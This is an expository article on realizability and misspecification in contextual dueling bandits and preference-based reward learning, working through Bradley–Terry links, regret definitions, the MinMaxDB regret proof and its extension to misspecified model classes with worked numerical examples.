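# Realizability and misspecification in oracle-based preference learning

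## Preference learners and the realizability assumption

Preference-based learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses comparisons to learn what people want. A person sees two search rankings, or two chatbot answers, and reports which is better. People often find this easier than scoring each one on an absolute scale. Developers of large language models use the method in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Theorists study a simpler version of the problem, the dueling bandit, for which they can prove that certain algorithms make few poor choices in the long run.

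Many of those proofs assume that the set of candidate models the algorithm searches contains the true one. Theorists call this assumption realizability, and its failure misspecification. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) remark in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* that exact realizability does not typically hold in practice. It would be surprising if it ever held for human judgements about text. When it doesn't hold, how useful a proof remains depends on how the assumption fails, how that failure is measured, and what standard the learner has to meet.

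### The protocol

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) set up the problem in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* in the form that later work has kept. In each of $T$ rounds, a context $x_t$ arrives, such as a search query or a prompt. The learner picks two of $K$ available responses, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and observes which one wins. The outcome is noisy, so the same pair in the same context may have a different winner next time.

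Write $p^*(x,a,b)$ for the probability that response $a$ wins against response $b$ in context $x$. This function is the preference model. Theorists often work instead with the margin

$$f^*(x;a,b) = 2p^*(x,a,b) - 1,$$

which runs from $-1$ (the first response always loses) to $1$ and equals zero for an even match. For a given context the margins fill a $K \times K$ table, the preference matrix. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, let the matrix itself vary at random from round to round and define $f^*(x)$ as its average given the context. The averaging matters, because two users who type the same query may disagree and the learner can only ever estimate the mean of their preferences. Exchanging the two responses flips the sign of the margin. Beyond that, the protocol places no restriction on the table, so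 $a$ may usually beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $c$ beat $a$.

### Rewards and link functions

Reward models add a good deal of structure. They posit a reward function $r^*(x,a)$, which gives each response a number, and a link function $\Phi$, an increasing function that turns a reward difference into a probability:

$$p^*(x,a,b) = \Phi\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \Phi(z) + \Phi(-z) = 1.$$

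With the logistic link $\Phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward difference of 1 gives a win probability of about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) also lists the linear link $\Phi(z) = (z+1)/2$, which can be used when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative Gaussian distribution.

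A link function encodes an assumption about annotators. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe a model in which every response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, and if it follows a Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic form to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

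The slope of the link also determines how much a learner can infer about rewards from a comparison. Wu and Sun write $\kappa$ for the reciprocal of the smallest slope over the range of possible reward differences. For the logistic link and differences up to $H$, $\kappa$ is $2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}$, or about 150 at $H = 5$. When one response wins almost every time, the slope is small, so a tiny error in the estimated probability corresponds to a large error in the estimated reward difference.

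The reward class $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner searches over. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the reward was linear in known features or belonged to a kernel space. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) allows an unknown non-linear reward, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) takes the reward from a rich and generic class.

### Why large classes call for oracles

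If the class is small, the learner can list all the candidates and reweight them after each comparison. Dudík and colleagues' first algorithm does this for policies, which map each context to a response, and it needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. Large classes are manageable statistically, since good regret bounds grow only with the logarithm of the class size, but classes of decision trees or neural networks are far too large to enumerate. Theorists therefore assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves some standard problem over the class, and ask how well a learner can do with a modest number of calls to it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats choosing a reasonable oracle as the first step towards any computationally efficient algorithm.

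A regression oracle predicts outcomes. In the online version of Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, it issues a prediction $\hat y_t$ for the input $z_t$ (here a context and a pair of responses), then sees the outcome $y_t$. Its total squared error may exceed that of the best function in the class, picked in hindsight, by no more than a known amount $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(y_t - g(z_t)\big)^2.$$

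The square-loss regret bound $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ can be as small as $2\log|\mathcal{F}|$ for a finite class $\mathcal{F}$. Unlike an online oracle, an offline regression oracle takes a whole dataset at once and returns the best fit. Maximum likelihood estimation, which is used in practice to fit Bradley–Terry reward models, does the same with logarithmic loss instead of square loss.

A policy-optimisation oracle takes a list of contexts, with a loss for every response in each, and returns the policy in a class $\Pi$ with the lowest total loss. It does not model outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin object that finding this policy is intractable even for simple classes, so implementations use heuristics.

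A posterior-sampling oracle starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it on the data and draws one model at random from the posterior. The learner then acts as if that draw were correct, as *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) puts it. Wu and Sun use posterior sampling because earlier preference-based methods required the learner to maintain a shrinking set of still-plausible policies, which nobody knows how to do efficiently even in small tabular problems. Foster and Rakhlin point out that exact posterior sampling is itself efficient only for certain simple classes, and that elsewhere practitioners use approximations such as bootstrapping, mostly without strong guarantees.

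### Realizability for preference models and for rewards

Saha and Krishnamurthy assume that a class $\mathcal{F}$ of preference models contains the true model $f^*$. This assumption does not require preferences to come from rewards. Reward-based work instead fixes a link function $\Phi$ and assumes that some reward function $r^* \in \mathcal{R}$ generates the true preferences through $\Phi$.

The reward version is the stronger assumption. Every $r \in \mathcal{R}$ yields a preference model once the link is in place; call the set of all these models $\mathcal{F}_{\mathcal{R},\Phi}$. If the reward assumption holds, then $f^*$ lies in $\mathcal{F}_{\mathcal{R},\Phi}$ and in every class that contains it. The converse fails, because a class of preference models may include members that no reward generates. Under Bradley–Terry the log odds of a win are a difference of rewards, so around any loop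 of responses they must sum to zero:

$$\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + \big(r(b)-r(c)\big) + \big(r(c)-r(a)\big) = 0.$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that log odds admit a Bradley–Terry reward if and only if all such cycle sums vanish. This condition is restrictive. With ten responses, for example, a preference matrix has 45 free entries, while a reward function has only nine free differences.

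An oracle-based learner's regret bound gets worse as $\mathcal{F}$ grows. When Saha and Krishnamurthy let $\mathcal{F}$ cover essentially all preference matrices for a single context, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ grows like $K^2$ and their regret bound becomes $\sqrt{K^3T}$ up to logarithmic factors, a factor of $K$ above the best possible rate.

Analyses of posterior sampling often build the realizability assumption into the performance measure. Wu and Sun, for example, bound Bayesian regret, which averages regret over true models drawn from the learner's own prior. This average excludes any true model outside the prior's support.

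### Three ways for the assumption to fail

The link may be wrong. Suppose three responses have rewards 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and a linear link generates the comparisons. Each response then beats the next best with probability 0.7, and the best beats the worst with probability 0.9. Odds multiply under a Bradley–Terry model, so one that matches both 0.7s must predict $49/58 \approx 0.845$ for the best against the worst. It ranks the responses correctly but gets that probability wrong. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the link too, by alternating gradient steps on the ratings with a monotone regression for the link. If each prompt has only two responses and the rewards are unrestricted, the comparisons cannot reveal a wrong link, because some reward difference reproduces any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

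A preference learner can have the correct link function but a reward class too small to contain the true reward. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have rewards 0, 1 and 0 under a true Bradley–Terry model, and the learner's reward class contains only functions of the form $\theta \times \text{length}$, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. If each of the three pairs is compared equally often, the best fit is $\theta = 0$. This fit gives each answer a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although the medium answer actually beats each of the others 73% of the time.

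There may also be no reward function that represents the preferences. If one annotator ranks three responses $a, b, c$, another $b, c, a$ and another $c, a, b$, then two thirds of them prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds $b$ to $c$, and two thirds $c$ to $a$. A reward would have to satisfy $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$, which is impossible. As Dudík and colleagues observe, a population's preferences need not be transitive even when each member's are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a four-response table with a cycle in which $b$ beats $d$ with probability 0.98, $d$ beats $c$ with 0.944 and $c$ beats $b$ with 0.644. Mixtures of annotators can also violate the Bradley–Terry form without any majority cycle.

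These failures are easy to confuse in data. The log odds in the straight-line example sum to about $-0.50$ around the loop, so they fail the Bradley–Terry criterion even though a reward function generated every comparison. A non-zero cycle sum rules out the logistic link with any reward function, but ruling out every increasing link requires stronger evidence, such as a majority cycle. Similarly, the results in *Neural Dueling Bandits* carry over to Thurstone's link and others as long as the preferences obey stochastic transitivity, which excludes majority cycles.

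### A harmless error, and a hidden one

An error in the reward that depends only on the prompt does not affect the preference model. If $r(x,a)$ is replaced by $r(x,a) + c(x)$, both responses to a prompt gain the same amount, so the difference between their rewards stays the same, and so does the probability of every comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition about the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but the argument works for any link function. A reward class therefore needs to contain $r^*$ only up to a shift for each prompt, and it does not have to represent how easy or pleasant a prompt is.

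The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues study annotation schemes that compare responses across prompts, where a term $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$ remains, which the class has to model. Without such comparisons, the data provide no information about reward levels across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that fitted utilities can be meaningfully compared only between items, or features, connected by similar training comparisons.

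Terms that depend on the response do not cancel, and they can distort the learned reward without violating realizability. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who partly fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default itself behaves like a score, a Bradley–Terry model represents the comparisons exactly, and the fitted reward absorbs the default. Realizability concerns the process that generates the comparisons, so it does not guarantee that the annotators would, on reflection, endorse the reward behind those comparisons.

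### How far the truth lies from the class

The misspecification level $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the true preference model to the nearest member of the class. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) notes that works differ in how they define it. On the scale of win probabilities, the strictest definition takes the worst case over all contexts and pairs:

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sup_{x,a,b} |p(x,a,b) - p^*(x,a,b)|.$$

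One can also average the squared error under a given data distribution $\mu$, for instance that of an existing set of comparisons:

$$\varepsilon_\mu = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{(x,a,b)\sim\mu} \big(p(x,a,b) - p^*(x,a,b)\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

The remaining option averages along the learner's own path, with $q_t$ the distribution from which it draws its pair in round $t$:

$$\varepsilon_T = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim q_t} \big(p(x_t,a,b) - p^*(x_t,a,b)\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

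Neither average can exceed the worst case, but no general inequality orders the two averages, and the gaps can be wide. The earlier example, with short, medium and long answers and the class $\theta \times \text{length}$, can be extended to show this. A rare prompt, one in 10,000, is added with two answers of equal length whose true rewards differ by 3. Every model in the class gives that pair even odds, an error of 0.453. On the common prompt, the existing data compare only short with medium, and $\theta = 1$ fits those comparisons perfectly. A learner starts from this fit, duels its two top-ranked answers, and refits on the latest batch alone. With $\theta = 1$ it duels long against medium, long loses, and the refit gives $\theta = -1$. With $\theta = -1$ it duels short against medium, short loses, and the refit returns to $\theta = 1$, so the learner alternates between the two values indefinitely.

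| Misspecification level | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Worst case, $\varepsilon_\infty$ | 0.453 |
| Mean square under the existing data, $\varepsilon_\mu$ | 0.0045 |
| Mean square along the learner's choices, $\varepsilon_T$ | 0.231 |

The learner's error is about 50 times larger than the existing data indicate. The best-fitting member of the class, which statisticians call the pseudo-true model, also changes from $\theta = 1$ for one batch of data to $\theta = -1$ for the next.

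In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) also found this oscillation in simulations of an ordinary bandit, where the learner picks one action and sees its reward, so it is not an artefact of the toy example. One action gives a reward of 1 when the context, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds one half, and 0 otherwise. The other always gives 0.5. They ran FALCON+, a regression-based algorithm with optimal guarantees under realizability, with a linear model. In some periods it came close to the best linear fit and chose almost perfectly. Those good choices skewed the next batch of data, which led to a poor fit. The resulting mistakes made the data balanced again, which led to another good fit. Average regret fell at first and later rose again.

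Published definitions guard against this feedback in different ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take the mean-square error under the worst distribution of actions that a model in the class can induce. Foster and colleagues average over the contexts that occur but take the worst action in each. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) takes the worst case over all contexts and actions. The scale on which error is measured also matters. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the nearest Bradley–Terry model by least squares on log odds, where the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is about 17 times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.51.

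### Reward regret, best-response regret and policy regret

Regret adds up what the learner loses by its choices over $T$ rounds. It is sublinear if the average loss per round tends to zero. Where a true reward exists, reward regret compares both chosen responses with the best response $a_t^*$ in each context:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ 2r^*(x_t,a_t^*) - r^*(x_t,a_t) - r^*(x_t,b_t) \big].$$

Without a reward function the expression has no meaning. Saha and Krishnamurthy introduced best-response regret, which needs only the preference matrix:

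$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{a} \; \tfrac12 \, \mathbb{E}_{(a_t,b_t)\sim q_t} \big[ f^*(x_t;a,a_t) + f^*(x_t;a,b_t) \big].$$

An opponent who knows the true preferences and the learner's distribution $q_t$ picks the strongest reply in each context. The expectation over the learner's randomness is essential because, in a perfect three-way cycle, any fixed pair of responses loses to some reply by an average margin of at least one half, whereas a learner that draws both responses uniformly at random cannot lose on average. If a reward exists, the slope of the link implies that reward regret is at most $\kappa$ times best-response regret.

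Policy regret, from Dudík and colleagues, holds the opponent to a single policy from the class $\Pi$ for all rounds. Write $m_t(a)$ for the margin of response $a$ in context $x_t$, averaged over the learner's two choices $a_t$ and $b_t$. Policy regret is then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\big(\pi(x_t)\big).$$

This opponent is weaker. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, policy regret exceeds best-response regret by at most a term of order $\sqrt{T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, so a good bound on best-response regret also gives a good bound on policy regret.

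Low policy regret does not imply low best-response regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy state that without realizability, sublinear best-response regret is impossible, while low policy regret remains attainable. An invented example shows why. Suppose every context is new and has two possible responses, and a single coin toss for each context decides which response always wins there. Past duels then give no information about the next context. An opponent who chooses the best reply in each round gains one half per round in expectation, hence $T/2$ in total, whatever the learner does. Reward regret is linear for the same reason if the winner has reward 1 and the loser 0. Yet if $\Pi$ contains only the two constant policies, each giving one of the responses in every context, a learner that picks at random has policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, because neither policy beats it on average.

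The impossibility result concerns the worst case over rich sets of contexts. With a single context, the learner's class can include every preference matrix, so realizability holds automatically. The possibility result is also limited, because low policy regret guarantees only that no policy in $\Pi$ would have done much better, and every policy in $\Pi$ may be poor. Foster and colleagues distinguish such agnostic guarantees, which compare the learner with the best policy in the class, from misspecification bounds, which compare it with the true optimum and add a penalty for the distance $\varepsilon$. Dudík and colleagues' algorithm attains the optimal rate but requires heavy computation because it keeps track of every policy in $\Pi$. Saha and Krishnamurthy left open whether an oracle-efficient learner can match that rate.

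## Where regression-oracle learners use realizability

Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm MinMaxDB adapts SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin designed for ordinary contextual bandits, with losses in place of rewards. If the true preference model lies in the class that the regression oracle searches, MinMaxDB's best-response regret is at most $\sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. Most of the proof makes no assumption about where preferences come from. It uses realizability in only one step, which turns a guarantee about predicting noisy outcomes into one about closeness to the true preferences. This step also works when the class does not contain the true model, but the regret bound then has an extra term for model error.

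### One round of MinMaxDB

After receiving the context $x_t$, the learner asks the oracle for the predicted margin of every pair of responses, which makes 45 predictions when $K = 10$. It enters them in a $K \times K$ table $\hat Y_t$ and fills the other half by flipping signs. It then looks for a probability distribution $\sigma_t$ over responses that satisfies, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_b \sigma_t(b)\,\hat Y_t(i,b) + \frac{2}{\gamma\,\sigma_t(i)} \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

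The learner draws both responses independently from $\sigma_t$, observes the outcome $o_t$ (1 if the first response wins, $-1$ if it loses) and passes the result to the oracle as a new training example. The two draws may coincide, and often do when $\sigma_t$ puts most of its probability on one response. Comparing that response with itself adds no regret if it is the best one.

The sum on the left is the predicted margin of response $i$ against an opponent drawn from $\sigma_t$. The condition therefore rules out any distribution that some response would beat clearly, according to the predictions. The other term on the left grows as $\sigma_t(i)$ shrinks, so the learner may neglect a response only if the predictions have it losing. Write $\ell_t(i)$ for the margin by which $i$ is predicted to lose. Rearranging the condition gives

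$$\sigma_t(i) \;\ge\; \frac{2}{5K + \gamma\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

SquareCB similarly gives each action other than the apparent best a probability of $1/(K + \gamma \cdot \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in predicted loss between the two.

A larger exploration rate $\gamma$ means less exploration, despite the name. In an invented case with two responses, one has a predicted 70% chance of winning, a margin of 0.4. At $\gamma = 100$, the condition allows the learner to draw the weaker response between 4.1% and 18.8% of the time. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the range falls to between 0.5% and 2.0%.

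Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a suitable $\sigma_t$ exists whenever $\gamma \ge 2K$, whether or not the predictions are correct. They treat the search as a game between the learner, who picks $\sigma_t$, and an opponent, who picks a distribution over responses to make the left-hand side large. By the minimax theorem, the learner does no worse by moving first than by moving second, so they can assume the learner moves second and copies the opponent's distribution, with a small uniform component mixed in. Any distribution has a predicted margin of zero against itself, because swapping two responses flips the sign of their margin. The uniform component adds at most $K/\gamma$ to the left-hand side and the exploration terms add at most $4K/\gamma$, which gives the $5K/\gamma$ in the condition. Finding $\sigma_t$ is a convex problem in $K$ unknowns, so solving it takes time polynomial in $K$.

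### An inequality that holds for any preference matrix

The next part of the proof bounds the regret of a single round by the oracle's squared prediction error in that round. Let

$$E_t = \sum_{a,b} \sigma_t(a)\,\sigma_t(b)\,\big(f^*(x_t;a,b) - \hat Y_t(a,b)\big)^2$$

be the expected squared error on the pair that the learner draws. Suppose an opponent replies with response $i$. Its true margin against $\sigma_t$ is its predicted margin plus an error $e(i)$, the average over $b$ of $f^*(x_t;i,b) - \hat Y_t(i,b)$. The sampling condition limits the predicted margin to $5K/\gamma - 2/(\gamma\sigma_t(i))$. For the error, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

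$$e(i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\sigma_t(i)} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\sigma_t(i)\,e(i)^2.$$

The term $1/(\gamma\sigma_t(i))$ is smaller than the $2/(\gamma\sigma_t(i))$ that the sampling condition subtracts, so the two together contribute nothing positive. The remaining term is at most $\tfrac{\gamma}{4}E_t$, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Hence, for every possible reply,

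$$\max_i \sum_b \sigma_t(b)\, f^*(x_t;i,b) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\,E_t + \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the round's best-response regret. This argument is a slight variant of one in Saha and Krishnamurthy's appendix. They split the error term with $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma/4$, which gives $\sqrt{10}$ instead of the $\sqrt{5}$ in their main theorem.

The proof depends on exploration because a rarely drawn response adds little to $E_t$ even if the oracle's estimate for it is far off. The subtracted term $2/(\gamma\sigma_t(i))$ is largest for those responses, so it allows larger errors where data are scarce.

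The inequality holds for any matrix $f^*(x_t)$. The matrix may contain cycles, come from a mixture of annotators or an unknown link, or change from round to round. Foster and Rakhlin similarly observe that, for SquareCB, an adversary could choose new true losses each round without affecting this part of the analysis.

### The step that needs a true model

Summing over rounds bounds total regret by $\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\sum_t E_t + 5KT/\gamma$, so the proof still needs a bound on $\sum_t E_t$. The oracle's guarantee does not give one directly, because it concerns squared error against the observed outcomes, which are always 1 or $-1$, whereas $E_t$ measures error against the underlying margins.

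Let $\hat y_t$ be the prediction for the pair drawn in round $t$, let $f^*_t$ be its true margin, and let $g_t$ be the margin that some fixed model $g$ in the class assigns to it. Expanding the squares gives

$$(\hat y_t - o_t)^2 - (g_t - o_t)^2 = (\hat y_t - f^*_t)^2 - (g_t - f^*_t)^2 + 2(\hat y_t - g_t)(f^*_t - o_t).$$

Given everything that happened before the outcome, $o_t$ has mean $f^*_t$, so the last term has mean zero. The oracle's guarantee bounds the sum of the left-hand sides by $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. Taking expectations leaves

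$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T E_t \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T (g_t - f^*_t)^2.$$

If the class contains $f^*$, choosing $g = f^*$ makes the last sum zero. The proof uses realizability only in this step. Setting $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ then balances the two parts of the regret bound and gives $\sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$.

Saha and Krishnamurthy state the realizable version without the expectation. Foster and Rakhlin's version, for SquareCB with losses between 0 and 1, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its right-hand side is $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 16\log(2/\delta)$. The difference affects the constants but not the role of the realizability assumption.

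### Redoing the step without one

Saha and Krishnamurthy do not work out the misspecified case, but the display above nearly contains it. The derivation that follows extends their proof. Choose for $g$ the member of the class with the smallest expected error along the learner's path, and define

$$\varepsilon^2 = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T (g_t - f^*_t)^2 .$$

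The expected total of the $E_t$ is then at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \varepsilon^2 T$. With $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/(\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \varepsilon^2T)}$, expected best-response regret is at most

$$\sqrt{5KT\big(\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + \varepsilon^2 T\big)} \;\le\; \sqrt{5KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + \sqrt{5K}\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

The earlier bound still holds with an extra term of $\sqrt{5K}\,\varepsilon$ per round, which more data does not remove. Showing that no learner can avoid the factor $\sqrt K$ would require a lower bound.

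This $\varepsilon$ is on the margin scale from $-1$ to $1$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points in the win probability. It also differs from the path-based level $\varepsilon_T$ defined earlier in that its infimum comes before the expectation, so a single model $g$ must be used for all the paths the learner might take. If $g$ could depend on the outcomes, the cross term would no longer average to zero.

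Best-response regret is at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\sqrt{5K}$. This limit is 0.14 for $K = 10$ responses and 0.045 for $K = 100$, where it corresponds to just over two percentage points of win probability. A reward model for open-ended text would have to be very accurate to stay below it.

The same calculation covers preferences that drift over time. If the truth in round $t$ is $f^*_t$ and no fixed model matches it across rounds, the discrepancy counts towards $\varepsilon$. Saha and Krishnamurthy suggest handling slow drift instead with an oracle that tracks the changing truth, which makes $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ larger.

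Results for ordinary bandits have the same form. Foster and Rakhlin prove a regret bound for SquareCB with an additional term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the worst-case error. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* argues that such a uniform level can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign problems. Foster and colleagues obtain the same form of bound with their less strict level, which averages over contexts. Their proof first replaces the true losses with those of the best model in the class, which adds $2\varepsilon T$ to the bound. This step requires the model to be accurate on the truly best action, which the learner may rarely take. MinMaxDB's inequality applies directly to the true matrix, so the derivation above doesn't need this step, and only errors on pairs that the learner draws count towards $\varepsilon$.

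Errors on neglected pairs still matter because the sampling condition makes the learner draw every response occasionally. The definition is also circular, since $\varepsilon$ depends on the path, the path depends on $\gamma$, and the formula for $\gamma$ contains $\varepsilon$. Using an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ that holds for every path removes the circularity. The worst-case level is one such bound, and the level used by Foster and colleagues is another when the contexts do not depend on the learner's choices.

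The same fix also works for other learners that share SquareCB's structure. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies learners that choose several actions at once and handles worst-case misspecification by using the misspecification-aware oracle of Foster and colleagues.

Offline oracles need a different argument. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) introduced FALCON and FALCON+ in *Bypassing the Monster*. FALCON+ is the algorithm that oscillated in the earlier simulation. When contexts are independent draws from one distribution, FALCON calls its oracle only about $\log T$ times, so each fitted model is used for many rounds. Simchi-Levi and Xu use realizability more globally than MinMaxDB does, to show that regret estimates are accurate for all policies at once. *Taming the Monster Every Context* repairs a proof for offline oracles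 by comparing each fitted model with a nearby member of the class instead of the truth, which adds the worst-case squared error to the bound.

### What the realizable tuning gives

The misspecified bound assumes that the learner chose $\gamma$ with $\varepsilon$ in mind. If it trusts its class and uses the realizable setting, the bound on $\sum_t E_t$ still holds, but $\gamma$ multiplies it by too much. Substituting $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ gives a regret bound per round of

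$$\sqrt{\frac{5K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}{T}} + \frac{\sqrt5}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{KT}{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}}.$$

The second term increases with $T$ if $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. A learner tuned for a long run under realizability explores less from the start, because the oracle's errors should become negligible on average, which does not happen under misspecification.

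As an invented example, let $K = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. By the bound $2\log|\mathcal F|$, an oracle regret of 100 corresponds to a finite class of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ models. Under realizability, $\gamma$ is 1,414 and the regret bound is $\sqrt{5 \times 10^9} \approx 70{,}700$, or 0.07 per round. Model error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raises the squared-error budget from 100 to 2,600. Tuning $\gamma$ with knowledge of $\varepsilon$ lowers it to 277 and gives a regret bound of 0.36 per round. Keeping $\gamma$ at 1,414 gives 0.95, which is hardly better than the trivial bound of 1.

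The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, with the oracle's regret held at 100.

| Rounds $T$ | Realizable class | $\varepsilon = 0.05$, informed tuning | $\varepsilon = 0.05$, realizable tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 2.82 |

At 10,000 rounds, statistical error dominates, so the learner's tuning hardly needs to account for misspecification. But tuning that assumes realizability has no guarantee at ten million rounds.

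These are upper bounds, so the learner may do better than they allow, but a small example shows that the danger is real. Suppose nine of ten responses are evenly matched and the tenth beats each of them 62.5% of the time. The class contains only one model, which correctly predicts comparisons among the nine but gives the tenth a 40% chance of beating each of them. At $\gamma = 1{,}414$, the sampling condition lets the learner draw the tenth response as rarely as 0.6% of the time. The model's root-mean-square error on the sampled comparisons is then only 0.049, yet an opponent who always plays the tenth response gains about 0.25 per round. At $\gamma = 277$, the learner must draw the tenth response at least 1.9% of the time, which raises the measured error to 0.087. If the class were richer, the oracle could then use about three times as many comparisons involving the tenth response to correct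 the mistake.

Informed tuning needs only an approximate value of $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is off by a factor $r$ in either direction, the regret bound is multiplied by $\tfrac12(r + 1/r)$, so a twofold error raises it by 25%. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ also raises the bound less in absolute terms than underestimating it. Tuning for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ when the learner's class is correct raises the per-round bound from 0.07 to 0.19, whereas tuning for a correct class when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raises it from 0.36 to 0.95. For ordinary bandits, Foster and colleagues remove the need to guess $\varepsilon$ by running several copies of the learner, each tuned to a different level of misspecification, and learning which to follow.

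### Oracles that assume realizability themselves

The derivation assumes that the oracle's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. Foster and Rakhlin also allow oracles with a weaker guarantee, that their predictions are close to the truth if the truth lies in the class. Either guarantee is enough under realizability, but their theorem for misspecified models uses the stronger one.

This matters for Bradley–Terry models with linear rewards, in which the win probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features. For such models, Foster and Rakhlin suggest using GLMtron, an algorithm for regression with a known link function, as the oracle, but they prove only the weaker condition for it. Saha and Krishnamurthy list it among the oracles for MinMaxDB. With GLMtron, the proof uses realizability a second time, to bound $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, and adding $\varepsilon^2T$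 is not enough to remove this second use. Finite classes avoid this problem because exponential weighting of their members achieves a suitable bound for arbitrary outcomes.

Foster and Rakhlin note that any strongly convex loss, such as logarithmic loss, can replace square loss under realizability. Without realizability, a class that is nearly correct for a square-loss oracle can be well short of correct for one that maximises likelihood. Repeating the derivation above with logarithmic loss replaces $(g_t - f^*_t)^2$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true outcome distribution to the model's, and that divergence is unbounded. If a response truly wins 99% of the time and the best model predicts 99.99%, the squared error in probability is 0.0001 but the divergence is 0.036.

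### From preference error to reward error

The errors discussed so far are all errors in preferences. Recovering the reward function requires inverting the link function, which can greatly magnify these errors.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true and all reward differences, true and fitted, lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then, by the mean value theorem, the error in the reward difference is at most $\kappa = 2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}$ times the error in the win probability, where $\kappa$ is the inverse-slope constant of Wu and Sun. This constant is about 150 at $B = 5$ and about 5 at $B = 1$. An error in the margin is twice the corresponding error in the probability, so the error in the reward difference is at most $\kappa/2$ times the error in the margin.

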